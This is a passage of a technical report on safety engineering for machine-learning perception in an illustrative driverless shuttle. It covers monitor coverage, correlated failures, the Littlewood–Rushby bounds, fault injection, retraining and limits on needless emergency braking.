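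The protection can fail in two ways. The monitor may miss the error, with probability *m*, or it may detect the error and hand over to a backup that fails, with probability *b*. Therefore

*q* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

For the shuttle, each probability is per obstacle that requires braking. Suppose that the network misses one obstacle in 1,000, the lidar program misses one in 1,000, and the emergency brake fails one time in 10,000. These and all later figures for the shuttle are illustrative. Then *q* = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011, and *p* × *q* is about 1.1 in a million. The protection cuts the risk by a factor of about 900 and brings the shuttle close to its target of one in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from missed detections, so a better brake would hardly reduce it.

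*p* must cover every dangerous error, including bad decisions about obstacles that the network has detected. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), perception rarely failed, so the accident risk depended mainly on how often the driving software failed after a correct detection. *p* must also reflect how often each situation arises in service (the *operational profile*). *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) divides a safety target for the whole system into targets for its components. It then estimates how often a learned classifier errs on a random input, using the operational profile and tests of whether small changes to an input alter the answer.

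### When one condition defeats both parts

The calculation above assumes that the lidar program does as well on obstacles that the network misses as on any others. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of the network's misses happen in conditions that also blind the lidar, such as dense haze. The lidar program then misses all of those obstacles and one in 1,000 of the rest:

*m* = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

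This raises *q* to about 0.051 and the risk to about 51 in a million, some 46 times the earlier figure. If a hundred shuttles meet 1,000 obstacles a day between them, they would fail to brake about 19 times a year instead of once every two and a half years. Even a much smaller overlap matters:

| Share of the network's misses that occur in blinding conditions | Failures per million obstacles |
|---|---|
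| None | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |

Making the lidar program better at detecting obstacles in clear air helps little with this. If it missed only one obstacle in 10,000 in clear air, the last figure would fall from 51 to about 50.

Average miss rates can hide the problem. Suppose dense haze surrounds one obstacle in 1,000, and in haze the network misses 5 per cent of obstacles and the lidar program misses all of them. This produces the 5 per cent overlap above, but the lidar program still misses only about two in 1,000 obstacles overall. Multiplying the two average miss rates puts the risk of both missing the same obstacle at two in a million, about a twenty-fifth of the true figure.

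Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two imperfect parts, A and B, either of which can make the system safe:

P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the average failure rates, and θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the chances that each part fails on a particular kind of obstacle. The covariance is positive when the same obstacles tend to be hard for both parts. In the haze example, the product is two in a million and the covariance is about 49 in a million. Designers rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

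Using two kinds of sensor does not make the covariance zero. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and lidar, which may both fail to detect a stationary object because the software for each sometimes has difficulty distinguishing the object from the background.

### Experiments with separately written programs

Much of the evidence on coincident failure comes from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 test of whether such programs fail independently. 27 students at two universities, working alone, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass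 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million tests.

Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student checked only one of these cases.

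Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the study inaccurately.

Two teams have since obtained similar results with programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same missile specification and used the same acceptance tests. Of the 48 programs they accepted, 27 never failed in a million trials. Two or more programs failed together on 429 trials, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same trials. The most common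 mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two sound programs can outvote it. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group share.

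Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve language models on 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed, 72 per cent did. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave only 24 per cent of the possible gain.

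None of these experiments gives a value of *q* for the shuttle. The programs in the experiments all solved the same problem from the same inputs, whereas the lidar program has its own sensor and an easier task than the network. But the experiments show that developing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail separately, and the result for extreme inputs suggests that the overlap in failures may be largest in the most difficult conditions.

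### Why testing cannot supply the missing number

Finding *p* is fairly quick. By the rule given earlier, if the network detects about 3,000 obstacles without a miss, we can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is no more than 0.001. The hundred shuttles meet that many obstacles in three days. The network must be considerably better than this to have a good chance of passing, because a network that missed one obstacle in 1,000 would get through 3,000 without a miss only about one time in 20.

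Showing that *q* is no more than 0.001 takes another 3,000 trials. As with a learned monitor, each trial has to be an obstacle that the network really missed, so the shuttles must meet about three million obstacles, which takes about eight years. The designers could use the same obstacles to test the whole shuttle directly against its target of one in a million. Splitting the risk into *p* and *q* therefore saves no testing if *q* has to be measured from real failures.

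A better network does not shorten the test. If it missed only one obstacle in 10,000, the designers could accept a *q* of 0.01 and would need only 300 misses, but each miss would take ten times as long to find, so the test would still require three million obstacles.

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical tests cannot show that life-critical software meets its stricter reliability targets. They also concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such low failure rates, so engineers cannot use that assumption to make up for the limits of testing.

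### Arguing from the design

Engineers often use the design to argue that the conventional part will work when the ML component fails. They list everything the two parts share, from power supplies to weather, and explain why none of it can make both fail. Some standards already require this analysis before engineers can split a safety requirement between components.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, because cameras, lidars and radars overlap only partly in what they can detect. The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of how much risk they remove. A lidar helps the shuttle in low sun, which dazzles the camera, but may not help in haze. The computers also need to be checked for common failures. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing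 in New Technologies*, warn that putting several aircraft functions on one chip, or a few, can complicate this check, although the different processing cores on a chip may also help reveal design errors.

Engineers usually combine the causes of an accident in a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a system failure back to basic events. The standard calculation assumes that these events are independent. For a vehicle with two redundant sensors, *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) compares a fault tree with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. In a Bayesian network, engineers can enter haze once as a cause that affects both the camera and the lidar.

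This also reduces the amount of data engineers need. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that they can estimate each part of the network from its own, smaller data set. For the shuttle, weather records could show that haze surrounds one obstacle in 1,000. Tests in haze could show that the network misses 5 per cent of obstacles there and the lidar program misses all of them. Multiplying these figures gives 50 double failures per million obstacles, without engineers having to wait for a real one.

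The calculation includes only the conditions that engineers have thought of. An unlisted condition that blinded the lidar and accounted for only 0.1 per cent of the network's misses would almost double the original risk of 1.1 in a million. The engineers must also show that the two parts fail independently within each listed condition. If the lidar program missed only half of the obstacles in haze, for example, they would still need to know whether the network missed the same ones.

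### Injecting faults

Engineers can also cause ML failures deliberately and count how often the protection catches them. In a simulator, 3,000 such tests might take a day instead of eight years. Bansal and colleagues used this method in their simulations by deleting obstacles from the learned component's output. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a general framework for evaluating safety with injected perception errors, whichever component they come from.

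These tests show whether the mechanism works, including whether the monitor responds and the brake takes hold in time, but not how well it handles the network's own errors. If engineers delete obstacles at random, nearly all the deletions will be in clear air, where the lidar works well. If haze surrounds one obstacle in 1,000, the tests would give a *q* of about 0.0021 even though the true value is 0.051.

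A more careful team would inject errors in the conditions where the network tends to fail, such as haze and low sun. The result then depends on whether the simulated haze scatters laser light as real haze does. It also depends on which conditions the engineers list, so fault injection can miss the same conditions as an argument from the design.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating how often two parts fail together. Their work grew out of the assessment of the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults. It was useful to ask how likely this second system was to contain any dangerous fault.

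Call the complex part A and the simple part B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously, however long it is in use. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that A fails on a given occasion and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that B is not perfect. Their argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system is safe whatever A does.
2. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
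3. B is either perfect or not, and this does not change from one occasion to the next. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are known, a failure of A on one occasion therefore reveals nothing about whether B is perfect.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

The third step would not work with two ordinary failure rates. When A fails, the occasion is probably difficult, so B is more likely to fail too. But a difficult occasion does not make B more likely to contain a fault. If the shuttle's network missed one obstacle in 1,000 and the lidar program had one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the risk would be at most one in a million, even though the two parts might fail on the same obstacles.

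For the result to hold, each part must be able to make the system safe on its own, and the two must share as little machinery as possible. "Perfect" has to mean free of dangerous failures, so a program that correctly follows a wrong specification does not count as perfect. Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately.

In practice, assessors don't know *p*<sub>A</sub> or *p*<sub>B</sub>, and their estimates of the two may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misread a requirement, assessors may suspect that the developers of B misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one number, *C*, the probability that some common fault defeats both parts. The bound becomes approximately

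P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the assessors' estimates. As plausible values, they suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *P*<sub>A</sub> and 10⁻² for *P*<sub>B</sub>, which gives a risk of about two in 100,000. The value of *C* is a judgement, based on the limits that UK nuclear assessors place on claims about common faults.

*C* also limits how much reliability can be claimed for any design of this kind. If *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000, ten times the shuttle's target. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this may be a reason to distrust claims of extreme reliability, or a sign that their method is too crude to assess such claims.

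Littlewood and Povyakalo later proposed an alternative, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose assessors are 95 per cent confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is. Their doubts add up to 15 per cent, so they can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, the product of the two claims. Their beliefs about the two parts need not be independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" part, which fails too rarely to matter in practice.

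### Why the argument favours a simple monitor

A learned monitor that reads camera images will certainly be wrong about some of them, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound shows no reduction in risk from adding it. Evidence that the monitor reduces risk has to come from testing it on real failures of the network.

Proof, review and testing of a short conventional program can support a claim that its probability of imperfection is low. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. This evidence does not depend on the network's failures, so collecting it does not require an eight-year wait. A machine-checked proof covers both easy and difficult cases. Each added feature makes such a proof harder, which is a good reason to keep the monitor small.

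The shuttle's lidar program does not fully qualify, because it is known to miss children lying on the road and obstacles in dense haze. Littlewood and Rushby recognise this difficulty. A monitor checks a measurable property, such as five laser returns in the path, that stands for a real event, such as a person in the way. How well the property matches the event varies from case to case, so assessors have to judge the match by its reliability rather than by whether it is perfect.

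The designers can still use the bound for obstacles that the lidar program should detect in every case, such as those in its proved detection region. Suppose that 5 per cent of the network's misses fall outside this group and the program has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect within it. The risk is then at most

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 51 in a million

before adding *C* and brake failures. The proof has dealt with the obstacles inside the group, but the designers still need evidence for the 5 per cent. They can reduce it by keeping the shuttle off the road in haze.

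A monitor also adds the risk of false interventions. The network's low miss rate does not reduce this risk, because the monitor can act needlessly at any time. If the lidar program checks the path ten times a second and wrongly brakes once in a million checks, a shuttle will brake for nothing about every 28 hours of driving. Littlewood and Rushby add the two risks, each weighted by how serious its consequences are. They conclude that a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is good enough for missed detections. For false interventions, designers may need one in a million, unless the consequences are mild or tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene.

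American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset.

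### How retraining changes the monitor's effectiveness

The share of errors that a monitor can catch depends on both the ML component and the monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed how much this share can change in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a neural network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. The same conventional program monitored all five versions, tracking obstacles by lidar and braking if a crash was imminent.

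They tested each stage on 2,400 trips with varying traffic. First, the network drove alone until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each trip exactly and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The share of crashes it prevented, which they call its coverage, equals 1 − *q*. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
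|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network by itself became about 30 per cent safer, but the car protected by the monitor became 13 per cent more dangerous. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. In the lightest traffic, coverage fell from 76 to 57 per cent. Engineers who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed that it still applied at stage 5 would have underestimated the accident rate by 39 per cent.

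Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their figures to apply to real vehicles. Even at its best, their car crashed about once every 2 km without the monitor. They trained the network only once, and in their method false interventions could not cause accidents. They present the experiment as proof that the effect can happen, and conclude that a safety argument must not assume it is rare.

The same could happen to the shuttle. Suppose retraining halves the network's misses to one in 2,000, but all the improvement is in clear air and the misses in haze remain at 50 per million obstacles. Because the lidar program already caught nearly all the clear-air misses, the total risk falls only from 51 to about 50.5 in a million, and *q* doubles to about 0.10. If the retrained network also missed twice as many obstacles in haze, the risk would rise to about 100 in a million, even though its overall miss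 rate would still be well below the original. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the ML component and its monitor together after every change to the ML component, which takes far more work than assessing them separately.

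## The extra requirements on the whole system

A shuttle that relies on its camera network alone has few safety requirements: the network must detect obstacles, the driving software must stop for them, and the brakes must work. Each part that engineers add as protection brings further requirements, some of which apply to the network rather than to the new part. The example here is the faster shuttle, which travels at 20 m/s on public roads, applies its emergency brake in 0.3 s and has a lidar with a guaranteed range of 40 m for obstacles 0.5 m high. All its figures are illustrative.

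Engineers can find many of the new requirements by asking what the added parts might do wrong. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA, a method that treats accidents as failures of control, to systems with ML components. Analysts take each command in the system and ask what would happen if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. For the lidar program's emergency braking command, the answers might be:

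| Fault in the command | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Absent | The shuttle hits an obstacle that the network missed |
| Incorrect | The shuttle brakes for nothing, and a vehicle behind hits it |
| Mistimed | The shuttle brakes too late to stop short of the obstacle |
| Out of sequence | The driving software pulls away before anyone has checked the road |
| Prolonged | The shuttle stays on a level crossing |
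| Stopped early | The brakes release while the obstacle is still ahead |

If the lidar program sends a command late or not at all, the shuttle is roughly as unsafe as it was without the program, but a needless or prolonged command adds a new hazard.

### Requirements for the monitor and the backup

Adding the lidar program and the emergency brake creates seven requirements:

| No. | Requirement | Reason | Verification |
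|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor has its own sensor and power supply | One dirty lens or blown fuse could otherwise disable both channels | Cover each sensor and cut each supply in turn |
| 2 | The network's software cannot overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time | A crash in the network could otherwise stop the monitor | Overload and crash the network's computer while timing the monitor |
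| 3 | Separate teams specify, build and test the two channels | One team could make the same mistake in both | Compare requirements that the teams wrote independently |
| 4 | The brakes take hold within 0.3 s after an obstacle comes into range | Each extra 0.1 s adds 2 m to the stopping distance | Worst-case timing analysis and track tests |
| 5 | The monitor causes at most one needless emergency stop in 1,800 hours | Vehicles behind may hit the shuttle | Count alarms while the monitor runs without control of the brakes |
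| 6 | The backup fails on at most one demand in 10,000 | A hidden fault would leave the shuttle unprotected | Inject faults and check that the daily self-test finds them |
| 7 | The shuttle can leave a place where standing still is dangerous | Emergency braking may stop it on a level crossing or at a fire | Review every stretch of the route and hold drills with remote operators |

The National Academies recommend separating the teams' data as well, with the verification team writing its own data requirements and collecting its own test data. They also suggest that several teams develop requirements independently, because close agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid. Disagreement can reveal an ambiguity before the designers write any code. For example, one team might define the shuttle's path as the width of the vehicle, while another adds half a metre on each side.

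Separate computing hardware takes up space and costs money. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners from the automotive and telecommunications sectors. A functional safety manager told them that mixing ASIL and QM components in one design requires memory protection and safe communication between the components. A developer of automated driving functions said that cars have little spare computing power, so a monitor must use very little of it or run on a separate device.

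The backup's failure target determines how often engineers must test it. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and a test every *T* hours finds them, the backup is unavailable for a fraction of the time equal to about λ*T*/2. Suppose such a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving. Testing at the start of each ten-hour day keeps this fraction to 5 in 100,000, within the limit of one in 10,000. Testing weekly, or every 70 hours of driving, would raise it to 35 in 100,000, more than three times the limit.

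Stopping is sometimes the wrong response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes an empty driverless Zoox vehicle that encountered heavy smoke in June 2026. The smoke hid an emergency fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while steering away, and stopped there. It then reversed under guidance from a remote operator, which an emergency brake alone could not have made it do.

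### Requirements for the network and the operating domain

The protection also changes what the network has to deliver:

| No. | Requirement | Reason | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The network detects obstacles at 110 m | The driving software can then stop gently without triggering the monitor | Test on whole sequences of images |
| 9 | The network sends a time-stamped output every 0.1 s, and the driving software treats a gap as a fault | Old data would put obstacles in the wrong place | Delay, repeat and delete outputs on purpose |
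| 10 | The network reports calibrated uncertainty | The driving software can slow down when the uncertainty is high | Compare stated probabilities with actual results |
| 11 | The shuttle detects that it is about to leave its operating domain and slows down first | Neither the network's test results nor the lidar's guarantee holds outside it | Drive towards artificial fog and heavy rain on a test track |

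The network needs a range of 110 m because the limiter stops the driving software from braking harder than 2 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 100 m, plus 10 m if the software takes half a second to react. Without the limiter, the software could brake at 6 m/s² and the network would need a range of only 43 m. The limiter, which the designers added to prevent needless hard braking, therefore more than doubles the required range. If the network detects an obstacle at less than 110 m, the lidar program should still stop the shuttle, but the passengers and the people in the vehicle behind will have to cope with an emergency stop.

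To check calibration, engineers could collect 1,000 detections that the network rated as 99 per cent certain. About ten should be wrong, and anything from 4 to 16 errors would be consistent with good calibration. The National Academies note that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that the data must closely resemble what the component meets after deployment. A network calibrated in summer, for example, may be overconfident in winter. One developer told Heyn and colleagues that his team's network was a black box because the supplier would not reveal the details. The shuttle's designers would therefore need to require calibration, and access to the data behind it, in the supply contract.

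The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) points out that detecting the edge of the operating domain is a function older vehicles did not need. This function can fail in service. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It described the problem as a failure to detect degraded operation in poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation.

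The National Academies suggest "surrounding" the operating domain with training examples of every way to leave it, and then choosing a detector setting that catches essentially all departures with an acceptable number of false alarms. If the detector is an ML component, its errors can threaten safety too. The shuttle's designers could use a conventional check, such as testing whether the lidar still gets returns from reflective posts at known places along the route.

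The check must work well ahead of the shuttle. If a fog bank cuts the lidar's range to 20 m, the shuttle can travel through it at no more than about 13 m/s. Slowing to that speed from 19.6 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 3 s and 52 m, so the shuttle must start braking 52 m before the fog. The posts therefore have to be visible from further away than 40 m, the range at which the lidar is guaranteed to detect ordinary obstacles.

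### Needless braking on public roads

To set the limit on needless stops, the designers need to know how often these stops lead to crashes. Several US cases give a rough idea. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly. Claims Journal (2019) reported on a similar investigation of the Nissan Rogue. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) describes Hyundai's recall of 421,078 vehicles because "conservatively tuned" camera software could brake earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Teslas that could slow down for no visible reason under cruise control or driver assistance.

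| Vehicles | Reports of unexpected braking | Crashes in those reports | Crashes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | 7 |
| Nissan Rogue | More than 840 | 14 | Under 2 |
| Hyundai cars and pickups | 376 | 4 | 1 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | About 25,900 | 0 | 0 |

The truck reports include 13 with an alleged injury and one with a death. The shares in the last column probably overstate the risk of a single needless stop, because drivers are more likely to report a crash than a jolt. Tesla's braking was also milder than an emergency stop. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator, which nobody could do in a driverless shuttle. In June 2026, NHTSA closed the Tesla case, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but did not rule out a defect.

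Needless braking depends partly on the braking system's design. On the same truck models, one supplier's system had a significantly lower claim rate than the three versions of Daimler's own system.

Zoox's vehicles are closer to the shuttle because software drives them. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries, in a fleet of 258 vehicles. In one, according to Zoox's account to NHTSA, a motorcycle ran into the back of a test vehicle that had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. The braking came from the driving system, not from a separate monitor, but the same braking by a monitor would put a rider behind in the same danger.

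The risk of a rear-end collision depends heavily on how long the brakes stay on. If the shuttle brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second and then releases, it loses 3 m/s. A driver following at the same original speed, who takes 1.5 s to react, closes the gap by less than 4 m in that time, whereas a full stop could easily cause a collision. An early release is dangerous if the obstacle is real, so the lidar program should release the brakes only after several clear scans.

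### Setting a limit on needless stops

Without such a limit, designers could make the monitor as strict as they liked. Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every input triggers a warning and the network is safe but performs poorly. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore scores a monitor on three quantities. Safety gain is the improvement over the unmonitored system, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

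For the shuttle, the designers can derive a limit from

collisions per year = driving hours per year × needless stops per hour × share of stops that end in a collision

At ten checks a second and one false alarm per million checks, the lidar program stops a shuttle needlessly about every 28 hours of driving. The hundred shuttles together drive 365,000 hours a year, so they would make about 36 needless stops a day, or 13,000 a year. If one stop in 100 ends in a collision, as in the Hyundai reports, there would be about 131 collisions a year.

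If the designers can accept two, they must limit needless stops to one in about 1,800 hours, or one false alarm per 66 million checks. This requirement is much easier to verify than a limit on missed detections, because every hour of driving tests it. About 5,500 hours without a false alarm would verify it with 95 per cent confidence, and the fleet could drive those hours in five and a half days. During the test, the program would have no control of the brakes, and people would judge whether each alarm was justified. If a few false alarms occurred, the test would have to run longer.

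The designers could meet the limit by waiting for more lidar scans before braking. If each further scan eliminated nine in ten of the remaining false alarms, such as those from road spray, two more scans would reduce false alarms to one per 100 million checks, or one needless stop every 2,800 hours. The extra scans would also delay braking by 0.2 s.

### How a longer delay affects the other requirements

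Those two scans raise the delay before braking from 0.3 to 0.5 s. By the formula given earlier, stopping from 20 m/s then takes 0.5 × 20 + 20² / 12 = 43.3 m, which exceeds the lidar's guaranteed range.

| Delay | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 39.3 m | 20.2 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 41.3 m | 19.6 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 43.3 m | 19.1 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 45.3 m | 18.6 m/s |

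The designers can lower the speed to about 19.1 m/s, or to 18.6 m/s if they also allow 0.1 s until the next check. They can keep the speed and buy a lidar with a longer range. Or they can keep the current speed and lidar and accept a weaker guarantee, since at 43.3 m the lidar reliably detects only obstacles that are at least 53 cm high, rather than 50 cm.

A graded response recovers some of the lost distance. If the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s² while it waits for the two extra scans and then brakes fully, it stops in about 42 m. A false alarm that disappears during those scans gives the passengers only a slight jolt. But the lidar program now has two braking levels and a rule for switching between them, all of which engineers have to verify.

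Engineers also have to divide the total delay among the parts. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel allowed a hypothetical system that reads signs beside runways and taxiways 500 ms to detect a sign, and its network 100 ms to process each image. They also translated the system's requirement to recognise signs less than 75 m away into a requirement for the network to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. They chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the translation shows why changing a camera can invalidate a network's requirements even if the system's requirements stay the same.

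### The pressure to loosen thresholds

At one false alarm per million checks, the hundred shuttles make 36 needless emergency stops a day. They meet about 1,000 obstacles a day and the network misses one in 1,000, so the lidar program makes only about one necessary stop a day. Staff and passengers would see that 36 of every 37 emergency stops were needless. A failure to brake would occur only about once every two and a half years if nothing disabled both channels together, so managers would see far more reason to make the program less sensitive than to keep it as it was.

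Making the braking program less sensitive may be the right decision. Hyundai's remedy was new software tuned to drivers' expectations of when the car should brake and how close it should get. But engineers may check that complaints have fallen and forget to check whether the program misses more obstacles. Suppose the shuttle's designers raise the number of laser returns needed for braking from five to ten, and this doubles the program's misses to two in 1,000. Complaints would fall within days, but nobody would notice for years that the risk of hitting an obstacle had nearly doubled, from 1.1 to 2.1 in a million.

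Meeting the limit on needless stops from the start relieves much of this pressure. At one needless stop every 2,800 hours, the fleet would have one about every three days, and most emergency stops would be genuine.

### Logging and retraining

The last requirements concern what happens after the shuttle enters service:

| No. | Requirement | Reason | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A separate recorder stores the inputs and outputs of both channels for every intervention, every disagreement and a random sample of ordinary driving | Engineers need the data to judge whether stops were necessary and to find obstacles that both channels missed | Stage stops on a track and check that the recordings are complete |
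| 13 | Engineers reassess the network and its protection together after every retraining | Retraining changes which obstacles the network misses | Run the old and new networks on recordings used to train neither |
| 14 | Nobody changes a network, threshold or map without a recorded review | A small adjustment can break several other requirements | Audit the software versions in the fleet |

Hyundai's account of its recall shows how slow an investigation can be. The company began investigating in January 2025 after an owner complained. Its staff first reproduced the braking in June, analysed data from the vehicles' remote data system over the following months, and decided on a recall in May 2026. A full recording of each event might have shortened the investigation considerably.

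Retraining is a harder problem. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that frequent retraining breaks the link between the original requirements and a network's behaviour, and they found few practical remedies in the literature. The lidar program's code remains traceable to its requirements, but the program's effectiveness depends on which obstacles the network misses, and retraining can change those. The earlier calculation assumed that 5 per cent of the misses fall outside the lidar program's detection region. With monthly retraining, the fleet would produce only about 30 misses for each version of the network. Even if all 30 lay inside the region, the designers could be 95 per cent confident only that the true share outside it was below 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent share would mean a risk of about 100 in a million.

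Engineers can avoid this problem with good recordings. A year's recordings would contain about 365,000 obstacles, and a new network that misses one in 1,000 would miss about 365 of them. Engineers could run the network on these recordings in a few days and check how the lidar program had handled each obstacle the network missed. The recordings must also include obstacles that neither the old network nor the lidar program detected, so the recorder needs random samples, which people have to label. Labelling is imperfect too. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their second labels matched the first only 81 per cent of the time on average. People are probably more consistent about pedestrians, but the shuttle's designers would still need rules for unclear cases.

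Even a targeted correction needs a new assessment. After Waymo recalled its driverless cars for passing stopped school buses, NHTSA found that most of the incidents in its investigation had occurred after the date of the software fix. The agency opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

Changes to sensors need the same care. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data on needless braking coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

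### Evidence on engineering effort

Studies of these systems count challenges, documents and methods rather than working hours, so they measure the effort only indirectly. Heyn and colleagues identified 17 challenges in specifying training data and monitors. Five of their ten interviewees had difficulty defining metrics for a monitor to check. One reported that passing detections through a "second opinion" lowered the share of real objects the system reported. The sample is small, and the companies' own contacts suggested the participants, but their roles ranged from requirements engineering to functional safety.

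The researchers recommend dividing the safety requirement between the network and the monitor, which might allow a smaller and faster monitor. For the shuttle, that would mean giving the network an ASIL, which nobody knows how to justify for a component without a complete specification. The extra work on the training data could easily outweigh the benefit of a smaller and faster monitor.

Dmitriev and colleagues show how the required effort depends on what a network controls. A sign-reading network would need level D if it only read signs aloud to the pilot, level C if it could brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A if it helped steer an autonomous aircraft. They wrote eight requirements for the system and seven for the network, and concluded that a tailored process could meet all the necessary objectives at level D.

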